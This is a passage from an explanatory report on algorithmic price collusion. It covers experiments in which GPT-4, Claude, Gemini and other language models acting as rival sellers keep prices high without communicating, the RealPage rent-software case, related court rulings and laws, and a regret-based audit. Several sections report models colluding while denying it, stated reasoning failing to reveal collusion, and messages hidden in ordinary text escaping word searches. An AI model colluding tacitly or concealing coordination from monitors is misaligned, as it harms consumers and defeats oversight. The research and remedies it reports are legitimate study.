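Unlike the Q-learning programs in the earlier experiments, a language model can set prices without training in the market. It has already learned from a huge amount of text, some of it about competition, and a shop can start using it the same day with a few sentences of instructions. But the wording of those instructions can affect prices in ways the shop didn't intend. The model can also state its reasons for each price, which an investigator can read, though those reasons may not be what determined the price.

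### Two copies of GPT-4

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the first major experiments with language models as rival price setters. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, where each unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92.

In each of 300 periods, each copy received its instructions, its unit cost, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It explained its reasoning, updated the notes and set a price. The prompt left out the demand formula and the fact that the rival was also a program. The two copies could communicate only through their prices. In a separate test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes and in 6 of 12 without them.

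The researchers told the models to make long-run profit their top priority and didn't mention collusion, but prices still settled well above the competitive level. At one price change an hour, 300 periods would take less than two weeks, while a typical Q-learning run would take 97 years. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2. Its average price over the last 50 periods was $1.79, and its profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 85% for Q-learning programs.

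### One sentence in the instructions

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. In the first, they told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. The average price was $1.69 with the second version. The first led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopolist's.

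The reminder gave the model no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked it whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either version of the instructions. The wording seems to have changed what the model emphasised. Something similar happened in auctions, where bidders whose instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for bidders whose instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

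A shopkeeper who writes "don't undermine profitability" isn't asking for collusion and may not know that the phrase raises prices. Asking the model wouldn't reveal the risk either. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

Changing the wording can also fail to have the effect economic theory predicts. Fish and colleagues tried to make the sellers less patient, which should lower prices, by adding a statement to the second version that earning profit sooner is always better than earning it later. The average price stayed at $1.69, and price wars came up in the models' plans 1.7 times as often.

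### Price wars in the models' plans

To find out why the models kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the models' written plans. Of about 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Of those 221, 60% came from models given the first version of the instructions.

A written plan may not affect behaviour, so the researchers tested whether these sentences did. They rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced one seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 4 cents. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, it fell by 4 cents, so erasing the notes can't explain both results.

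The plans therefore influence prices, but 4 cents is a small part of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Actual retaliation was also mild. A rival's price cut of 10 cents was typically followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next period under the first version of the instructions, and about a fifth of a cent under the second. These figures come from ordinary price movements, and a sudden deep cut might provoke a stronger response.

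Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, also found little retaliation in a version of the market with four sellers. After the first 30 periods, a seller run by Google's Gemini answered a new undercut with its own price cut only 22% of the time, and one run by Anthropic's Claude only 18% of the time. Yet a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to $1.50 while its rivals held theirs would have raised its profit from 20 to 34 cents per potential customer. The models passed up that profit, much as Q-learning programs do when they stop exploring too soon. But they may have avoided cuts because they predicted a price war that their rivals would not have started. That prediction could come from their training text, but Fish and colleagues point out that nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular documents.

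### Sellers that differ

Fish and colleagues mostly used identical sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, in the same market. Each experiment had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods. Each seller's instructions included a value for *d*, the weight on next period's profit, which was 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones.

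| The two sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one using a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |

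Patience affected the results here, unlike in Fish and colleagues' test. This is probably because a model given a *d* of 0 is instructed to ignore the future completely, whereas even a patient firm would rather have its profit sooner.

Of the differences tested, pairing a language model with a Q-learning program seems to lower prices the most, but the comparison is uneven. Prices never settled in the two experiments with this pairing, so Keppo and colleagues reported the lower of the two sellers' final prices. The Q-learning programs had also trained against other Q-learning programs, so the low prices may have come from meeting an unfamiliar partner, as in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's re-matching test, rather than from a mismatch between two types of AI.

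Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they measured all three against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers join. The market's demand formula gives the right comparison for each number:

| Sellers | Price | Competitive price for that number | Above the two-seller competitive price | Above the right competitive price |
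|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for a market of three. With five sellers, prices never settled, so the figure given is the lowest of their final prices, which means their average was at least 15% above the competitive price. Adding sellers weakened collusion, but much less than the reported 3% suggests, and less than in the early experiments with people.

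A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gives another reason for caution. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price, while a patient seller and a short-sighted one charged an average of $2.00. The difference in patience lowered the price, as before, but it probably helped the sellers too. The demand formula implies that if both sellers charge $2.31, each earns about 24 cents per potential customer, only slightly more than the 22 cents each would earn by competing. If both charge $2.00, each earns 33 cents.

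### Four models from four companies

Firms that choose their own AI suppliers might end up with different models without a regulator's help. Lee tested how much this would reduce prices, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Lee tried 11 combinations in a market with four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

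| The four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | $2.62 | –15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that the sellers lost customers, and the remaining customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. The sellers' negative gain therefore doesn't mean that they competed.

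Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most collusive market mixed Gemini and Claude. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller opened at $2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price.

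Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Even there, 3 of the 20 runs ended with near-monopoly profits.

Firms are unlikely to produce that much variety by accident. If four sellers choose independently among four equally popular models, the chance that they all choose different ones is 24/256, or about 9%. If the models' market shares are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, the chance is less than 4%. Popularity is uneven at least in finance, where most firms in the Cambridge survey used OpenAI's models. Keppo and colleagues' result suggests that choosing different sizes of the same model would help little. A Q-learning program might help more, but no firm has much reason to choose a worse program just to keep the market competitive, as with share trading.

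Differences in data and patience may arise more naturally, because firms buy different market data and face different pressure for quick profits. But no one can hide rivals' prices from a seller if anyone can look them up online.

Lee's mixed markets also show why it can be hard to assign blame. Gemini did the most to raise prices, but in every pairing with Claude or DeepSeek it earned less than its partner, which charged a few cents less. An investigator who looked for the seller that gained most could therefore pick one that had only followed the other's price increases.

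### Reading the models' reasons

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasoning would reveal collusion. They ran 300-round markets in which every seller used the same model, testing nine models with two sellers and eight of those with three. They then compared what each model wrote with what it did.

In one comparison, a separate language model listed the causal claims in the sellers' reasoning in the two-seller markets, such as that a rival's price affects the seller's own profit. Lee and Park checked whether the same links appeared in the record of prices, sales and profits, and scored the match from 0 to 1. In the three-seller markets, they checked whether the rivals a seller wrote about were the ones whose past prices helped predict its own prices.

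The other comparison was between sellers' stated intent and their prices. It measured whether sellers that wrote about competing then priced below their rival's last price, and whether those that wrote about cooperating priced above it.

In the two-seller market, OpenAI's GPT-5 earned profits 56% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 98%. With three sellers, these figures fell to 27% for GPT-5 and 36% for Sonnet. GPT-5 had the best score for cause and effect, 0.94. Sonnet scored only 0.68, but its stated intentions matched its prices better than any other model's.

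Accurate reasoning and high prices can therefore go together. GPT-5 would pass a check for false explanations alone. But someone reading Sonnet's reasoning for signs of cooperation would have found them, as Lee and Park acknowledge. Their results support the conclusion that reading the reasoning is not enough by itself, which is narrower than the claim in their subtitle that monitoring it "cannot detect collusion". They found no significant link between collusion and accurate reasoning, but nine models are too few to rule out a fairly strong one.

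Searching for suspicious words would be an especially unreliable way to detect collusion. The small open model Mistral 7B kept profits above the competitive level in both markets without using any cooperative language. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek mentioned collusion in 34% of periods, more often than Claude or Gemini, but markets with only DeepSeek sellers were much less collusive. The GPT model mentioned it in 0.1% of periods while charging some of the highest prices. A word search would also miss messages that models had hidden in ordinary text.

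Colosseum, a February 2026 framework for auditing groups of language-model agents, compares what agents write with what they achieve. It gives the agents a shared task and measures collusion by how far their joint result falls short of the best possible one. In its tests, agents sometimes wrote plans to collude but did little to carry them out, so reading messages can raise false alarms as well as miss collusion. Colosseum would need a different measure for sellers, who should compete, because its current one assumes that agents should cooperate.

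### Instructions, damages and an extra seller

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to two patient GPT-5-mini sellers, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, only 4 cents above cost. At that price, each seller would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few firms would adopt the instruction voluntarily. Keppo and colleagues add that checking whether firms had used it seems impractical for now.

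An instruction not to collude may also have no effect. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested remedies for collusion in a market where language models choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. It took the market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which rival models had divided two products between them without communicating. According to Lee's summary, telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

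*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in Fish and colleagues' two-seller market, using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. The results below are for sellers given the first version of the instructions, which led to higher prices.

| Remedy | Average price | Distance from the competitive to the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 57% |
| A warning that the market is monitored | $1.58 | 24% |
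| Expected damages taken from profits | $1.51 | 8% |
| An extra seller with random prices | $1.33 | –37% |

The warning costs almost nothing, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

The second remedy imitates the damages a cartel might have to pay. A simulated regulator keeps a running total of each seller's overcharges and estimates the chance of detection, which rises with the price. It multiplies the two and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. If a seller has overcharged by £200 and the chance of detection is 5%, its reported profit falls by £10. The models received only the reduced profit, not the formula.

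This remedy would be hard to apply because the regulator would have to know the competitive price. Firms also tend to pay real damages years after the overcharge, in a single sum that a pricing program could not easily connect with its earlier prices. A firm could build the deduction into its own software, but would do so only if it wanted lower prices.

The extra seller had the largest effect, even though it chose its prices at random from around $1.47 and didn't try to undercut the others. Adding it lowers the competitive price to about $1.38, so the last row uses a different scale. Someone would have to run this seller as a real business, with stock and staff. Garra also cautions that pushing prices below the competitive level isn't necessarily a good outcome.

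Changing the instructions worked better than either the warning or the damages. Sellers given the second version, which mentions that lower prices sell more, charged an average of $1.40 without any other remedy. But GPT-4 still charged an average of $1.69 with the same wording in Fish and colleagues' experiment, so a regulator couldn't assume that approved wording would work for every model. Garra's results come from a single model, with only seven runs for each remedy and version.

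### Language models that already set prices

Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude set prices in a small real shop.

No equivalent of the German petrol study exists yet for language models. Keppo and colleagues say that firms have started using them for pricing too recently to produce large-scale public data. The pricing experiments can't fill that gap, because they all use Calvano and colleagues' demand formula with the same costs and customers. Economists have written about this market in detail, so descriptions of it may even be in the models' training data. A real airline also faces limited seats, changing demand and rivals whose software may work quite differently.

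Pricing agents in real markets may also be able to contact each other, which the experiments prevented. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models with other ways to communicate used them to collude. This kind of collusion is explicit and can leave messages for an investigator to find.

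## RealPage and the law on shared pricing software

Competing firms can keep prices high by taking advice from the same supplier, even without programs that learn to do so. In the United States, many large landlords set rents with software from RealPage, a Texas company that said it had at least 80% of the market for such software. Renters and the US Justice Department accused RealPage of helping landlords collude. The resulting settlements restrict what its software can do, but courts still disagree about when sharing pricing software is illegal.

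### What the software did with landlords' data

The most detailed public account is the government's amended complaint of January 2025, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage settled before the allegations were tested at trial, though many of them quote its own documents.

Landlords used RealPage's two main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), to price about 3 million apartments. Every night the programs collected each apartment's rent after discounts, the length and status of its lease, and the number of people who had visited or applied. RealPage also drew on confidential records from its other products, which covered more than 16 million apartments, and called landlords over 50,000 times a month. Public listings show competitors' asking rents, but not their discounts or what existing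 tenants paid to renew.

AIRM used these records in three stages:

1. RealPage trained its models on millions of past leases and applications, usually three or four times a year.
2. Each night the program forecast how many apartments of each type a building would let, and recommended a new rent if letting was ahead of or behind target. It could also recommend a rise when letting was on target, if competitors' rents had gone up. It used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants a given change would gain or lose.
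3. It then set a price for each apartment and lease length. If many leases were due to end in the same month, it charged more for a new lease ending then, so that fewer apartments would be empty at once. It never charged less for a lease ending in a quiet month.

The limits on recommendations also favored higher rents. The program calculated a minimum and a maximum from competitors' rents but treated only the minimum as binding. If similar apartments nearby rented for $1,400 to $1,700, it could recommend $1,750 but not $1,390, no matter how many apartments were empty.

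### Making it easier to accept

A property manager could accept all the morning's price recommendations at once, but had to reject them one by one and give a business reason for each. The reasons went to a RealPage pricing adviser, who could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. An "auto-accept" setting approved changes without review, up to a default limit of 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the setting on with a limit of 0%, which accepted nothing, so that the advisers would later only have to argue for a higher limit.

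Landlords accepted 40–50% of recommendations between 2017 and mid-2023 by RealPage's definition, which required the final rent to be within 1% of the recommended one. The department pointed out that more than 85% of final rents were within 5%. That figure is weak evidence of influence, because it would include a manager who ignored a recommended 3% increase and left the rent unchanged. However, even when a landlord rejected a recommendation, the price could still reflect competitors' data, because the third stage could use it.

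### Colluding through a supplier

A hub-and-spoke conspiracy is a cartel organised by a go-between. The go-between, or hub, deals with each competitor separately, and the competitors, or spokes, never need to speak to each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator had demanded higher ticket prices in a letter sent to eight film distributors, with all eight named on it. The US Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer that the distributors had agreed with each other, because each knew that the others had received the proposal and that it would work only if they all joined in.

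The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp distinguishes two ways software could act as the hub. If a supplier collects competitors' data and sends back a summary, they are exchanging information, which is often legal. If each competitor also commits to charging the price the supplier recommends, the arrangement is price-fixing. Hovenkamp puts RealPage in the second category, but a 40–50% acceptance rate for its recommendations makes a firm commitment hard to show. The Justice Department made the more modest claim that landlords had agreed to share data and to use software they knew would align their prices.

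A shared supplier could also recommend a collusive price by mistake. Suppose the two car parks in the earlier example buy advice from the same company, whose program has data only from days when both sites changed their prices together. A £1 rise costs a site 20 customers if its neighbour's price stays the same, but only 10 if the neighbour's price rises too. The program estimates the loss at 10, so it recommends £6, the monopoly price, to both sites, though nobody asked it to coordinate them. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, say it is unclear whether RealPage's software relied on figures for when rivals' prices stay the same or for when they change too.

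The government's case also relied on direct exchanges between competitors, which left emails it could quote. In 2018 a director at the property manager Willow Bridge asked a counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, for its auto-accept settings, and got them. In 2020 a director at Camden collected sensitive information from at least four competitors, and Camden raised its limit on renewal increases to match one competitor's limit.

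RealPage argued that landlords could follow, change or ignore its recommendations, and that the software relied mainly on a building's own supply and demand. It said it used other landlords' data only in aggregated and anonymised form, to estimate how renters respond to price. When RealPage settled, its lawyer denied any wrongdoing and said the company wanted to avoid lengthy litigation.

### Better pricing or collusion?

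Rents could rise after landlords adopt the software without any collusion, because a landlord who notices strong demand sooner will raise rents sooner. Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate the two explanations with annual records from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas, which held 7.2 million apartments by the end. They worked out which management companies used which software from conference surveys, press releases and social media. The two explanations predict different patterns:

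| Comparison | If the software responds faster to demand | If it coordinates its users |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users have lower rents and fewer empty apartments | Users have higher rents and more empty apartments |
| Users and non-users in a boom | Users have higher rents and more empty apartments | The same |
| Users in areas where more buildings have the software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower |

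The software seems to have both helped landlords respond to demand and helped them coordinate prices. During the 2008–2010 recession, landlords who used it charged less than similar buildings nearby and filled more apartments, so it did help them respond to demand. In the recovery they charged more and had more empty apartments, which fits either explanation. But users also charged more and had lower occupancy where more of their neighbours had the same software. Faster responses alone can't explain that, though higher costs in those neighbourhoods could.

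To account for costs, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. For any assumption about how landlords behave, the model implies a profit margin, and subtracting that margin from the rent gives an implied cost. That cost shouldn't depend on things that affect only demand, so if it does, the assumption is probably wrong. The test favoured the assumption that users of the same software maximised their joint profit over one in which each maximised its own. There was no significant sign of coordination between users of different software.

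The test also pointed to coordination among users of Lease Rent Options (LRO), a rival product that RealPage bought in 2017. This complicates the theory that private data caused the problem, because LRO relied on information about competitors that landlords entered themselves, much of it from public websites. Either software can coordinate rents without a shared pool of private data, or the test detected something else that LRO's users had in common.

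The paper estimates the effect at $25 a month per apartment in 2019, less than 2% of the average rent in the ten cities. Calder-Wang and Kim's conference slides, dated six days later, give $53 and add that the work is "not forensic evidence of collusion". Across the 4.2 million apartments priced with the software, the total is about $1.3 billion a year at $25 a month (the paper gives $1.5 billion) and about $2.7 billion at $53. The data end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020, so they do not cover the version that uses AI most.

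The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gave an earlier, higher estimate of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The White House economists calculated what coordination would cost renters but didn't test whether it had happened.

*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) argues that sharing data can make landlords compete harder. In their model, a landlord who knows how full rival buildings are competes based on actual market conditions instead of an average. The paper also argues that landlords gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, since a full building can't take a competitor's tenants. An account in PYMNTS suggests that this explains why Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is so small. The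 argument is theoretical, and it doesn't explain why users' occupancy fell as the software spread.

Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are working on a more demanding test in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. They ask which rents could result if landlords competed with better information, whatever that information was. Rents too high to explain this way would point to collusion backed by a threat of retaliation. Their January draft describes the method, but its summary gives no results.

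### The Justice Department's settlements

The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. It announced a settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms:

| Part of the software | What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind each recommendation | Competitors' private lease records | The owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
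| Data for training the models | Private records from many landlords | Private records at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Price limits | A firm minimum and a flexible maximum | The same flexibility in both directions, set by the landlord |
| Auto-accept | Default limits, which advisers pressed landlords to widen | Limits that each landlord sets individually |

RealPage can't use models that detect differences between areas smaller than a state, so the models can't learn about a single city's market. It can no longer survey landlords for its pricing software, reward them for accepting recommendations, or host discussions of pricing strategy. If a new building doesn't have enough history, RealPage may use another owner's records, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it can't use the same records for competing buildings.

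A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible 18-month extension, and the government can inspect the code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. It carries no fine, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*.

A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, but reporting is inconsistent on whether the approval was final. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls it final in the headline and preliminary in the summary. In July the Justice Department still described the settlement as "proposed", but it used the same word for its settlement with the landlord LivCor, for which a judge had already issued a final judgment, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). The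 distinction makes little difference in practice, because RealPage had agreed to follow the terms while it waited for the court.

On 6 July 2026, in its latest step, the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge. Hovenkamp highlights it because it covers landlords' direct exchanges of information as well as price-fixing. According to the department's *Justice Department Reaches Proposed Settlement with Willow Bridge*, the company may not share sensitive information with competitors, use software that draws on their private data, or attend RealPage's meetings of competing landlords. It must also accept a monitor if it uses third-party pricing software that hasn't been certified under the settlement. Cortland, Greystar and LivCor had settled earlier. Camden and Cushman & Wakefield were among the other landlords the government had sued.

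Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 owners and operators. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The estimated overcharge was $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments, so the settlements equal about three and a half months of it. US law lets cartel victims claim three times their losses, so the sum is small if the estimate is right, but a settlement also reflects the chance that the renters would have lost.

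Critics object that the government's settlement targets private data when the problem is shared pricing. "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing," one told Common Dreams. The result for LRO gives that objection some support. But the changes to auto-accept and price limits apply regardless of what data the software uses, and they make it easier for a landlord to price differently from the others.

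### Hotels that shared software

Courts have been less receptive when plaintiffs could show that competitors shared software but not that they shared private data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued Las Vegas Strip hotels that used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the guests in August 2025. They had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with each other, and argued only that the hotels' contracts with Cendyn restrained competition. The court held that the contracts didn't restrain anyone, because each hotel had bought advice and remained free to set its own prices.

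In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, guests sued Atlantic City casino hotels that used pricing software from Rainmaker, which had also owned LRO. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024. The guests hadn't alleged that the software combined the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels had adopted it at different times over many years, which made a common plan less plausible. The guests appealed.

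Hovenkamp thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong. The Las Vegas hotels accepted most recommendations and could use an "autopilot" that put the software's prices straight into their booking systems. But a hotel may accept a recommendation simply because it is good advice. To show a common plan, guests would need evidence that a hotel accepted prices that made sense only if its rivals accepted theirs too. In the car park example, £6 is such a price, because either site would earn more by undercutting the other.

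Even courts that accept a claim of collusion disagree about how to judge it. In the renters' case against RealPage, the Tennessee court applied the "rule of reason", under which plaintiffs must show that an agreement harmed competition in a particular market. In a case against Yardi, another supplier of rent software, a court in Washington state treated the alleged arrangement as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal regardless of its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) argues that this choice can decide whether a case survives its first hearing. Evidence of harm like Calder-Wang and Kim's requires years of data, and renters seldom have it when they file a claim.

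### High prices without an agreement

All these cases depend on whether there was an agreement, and programs that learn separately may never make one. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts have long allowed competitors to watch and match each other's prices, as long as each decides alone.

European Union and British law reach somewhat further because they also prohibit "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but don't reach an agreement. Very little contact may be enough. In the *Eturas* case, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken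 part, unless they had objected, reported it or could otherwise rebut the presumption. But EU law also lets a firm adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Firms whose programs see only each other's public prices, like the Q-learning programs in the earlier experiments, could argue that they are only adapting in this way.

Lawyers were debating this gap long before pricing software existed. In 1962 Donald Turner argued that a few large sellers who take account of each other's likely reactions are behaving rationally, and that a court couldn't sensibly order them to stop because it would have to set their prices, as if they were public utilities. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high this way have chosen to do so, and that penalties could change their choice.

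Software strengthens Posner's side in one respect, because an investigator can copy a pricing program and test how it responds to a rival's price cut. An investigator can't directly examine a manager's reasons for keeping a price high. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making certain pricing algorithms illegal even if no one had agreed to use them. If the law banned programs that punish price cuts, firms could check whether a program complied before using it, but the ban would miss programs that keep prices high without punishment.

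A ban on the high prices themselves would be harder to obey. If a new office block brings each of the two car parks 60 more customers a day at any given prices, their competitive price rises from £4 to £6, which used to be the monopoly price. An owner who kept charging £6 could comply with the law one month and break it the next because demand had changed, and would need a good estimate of demand to know whether the price was legal. Firms that feared prosecution might give up useful software, including the kind that lowered rents in the recession.

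Lawmakers could instead regulate the data that goes into a pricing program. A ban on using competitors' private data would be simple to follow, because sellers can easily tell whether they are using it. McQuade (2025) takes a similar approach to rent software, arguing that existing law is inadequate and that new statutes should target only the features that make such schemes harmful. But a ban on private data would not affect sellers whose programs need only public prices, like Germany's petrol stations. Those sellers would need a different standard, such as whether their own records show a reasonable response to the market.

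### The rules now in force

California and New York have gone furthest in the United States, and both of their laws concern shared software.

| Rule | Status | Main prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt its prices |
| New York's law on rent software | Took effect on 15 December 2025 | Setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords and recommends terms |
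| Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act | A bill in the US Congress | Using pricing algorithms that incorporate competitors' private data |

AB 325 applies to all industries and covers software that uses competitors' data, whether public or private. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Hovenkamp believes the law would have changed the result in *Gibson*, but that is doubtful if the claim relies on the ban on coercion, since the hotels could refuse the recommended prices. The law is already at issue in a case about software that uses competing stations' data to recommend fuel prices and can send those prices straight to the pumps.

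New York's law covers only housing but is stricter. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses the prohibited kind of software can break it even if nobody is coerced and the data are public. A landlord who uses RealPage's redesigned software could therefore comply with the federal settlement but might still break New York's law. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates the First Amendment right to free speech.

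The federal bill would also presume an agreement when competitors share private data through a pricing algorithm, and would let the authorities demand a report on how an algorithm works. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced it in 2024 and again in January 2025. It will lapse when the current session ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

None of these three measures would clearly cover two sellers whose separate programs learn from public information to keep prices high. European and British competition rules hold firms responsible for their software, but they wouldn't clearly cover such sellers either. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a pricing algorithm is under the firm's control, like an employee, and feeding sensitive information into a shared tool can amount to collusion. In 2016, Britain's competition authority fined a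 seller of posters on Amazon for using repricing software to carry out an agreement not to undercut a competitor. That case was straightforward because the two sellers had agreed by email.

Britain's competition authority can act without proving an agreement. It can investigate a whole market and order changes if some feature of it harms competition. In 2014 its predecessor concluded that cement producers were coordinating tacitly, made one of them sell a plant, and restricted the letters in which producers announced price rises. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023. Such investigations are slow, but because they don't lead to fines for past prices, they don't punish a seller for a price it couldn't have known was too high.

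## Testing a seller's records for collusion

Cartel law generally requires an agreement, and a ban on high prices would leave firms and courts to work out the competitive price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that avoids both problems. Each pricing program would keep a record of its prices and sales, and a statistical test would show whether the seller had responded to its market as a competitor would. The auditor wouldn't have to read the program's code, prove its owner's intent or trust a language model's stated reasoning.

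### What regret measures

The test measures regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by following a different pricing rule against the same rival prices. Suppose a company sells a downloadable computer game for £10 and makes a profit of £50 a day. With rival prices unchanged, it would have made £80 a day by charging £8, so its regret is £30 a day. If that continues for months, the company is passing up profit that a competing seller would take. Either it prices badly or it has some reason not to cut its price, such as fear of a price war.

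Regret is calculated with rivals' prices held fixed, so it doesn't account for retaliation. In the car park example, each owner charging £6 has a regret of £45 a day, the difference between £405 and £360, even if undercutting would start a price war and lose the owner money in the end. The audit can therefore detect high prices whether threats of retaliation or poor learning keep them high.

A competitive seller also has some regret at first, while it is still looking for the best price. But well-known learning methods can shrink average regret towards zero whatever rivals do, so Hartline and colleagues think regulators could fairly require this of every seller.

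The audit depends on using calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which is stricter than external regret. External regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret measures how much the seller could have gained by replacing each price it used with a different one.

Suppose a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 30p and everyone else 66p, while its rival charges everyone 66p. No single price for all customers would have earned the seller more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 60p whenever it charged 66p, so it does have calibrated regret. Testing for calibrated regret is stricter, but it still allows prices to move together for good reasons, as when two hotels both charge more on days when business travellers are in town.

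If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, prices become competitive. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) traces this result to a theorem from 2000. Two programs without swap regret end up in an equilibrium of a single-round game, where threats don't work because nobody can carry them out later.

### How the audit works

1. Every day, the seller records its price, its sales, and the probability with which its program could have chosen each possible price.
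2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. This works because the program sometimes picks other prices at random. Suppose it charges £8 on a random 10% of days and sells 10 copies on each of them. The auditor counts each of those days as 100 copies and every other day as none, which gives the right average of 10 a day.
3. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the most profitable replacement and adds up the regret. The auditor repeats this for every cost the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest total.
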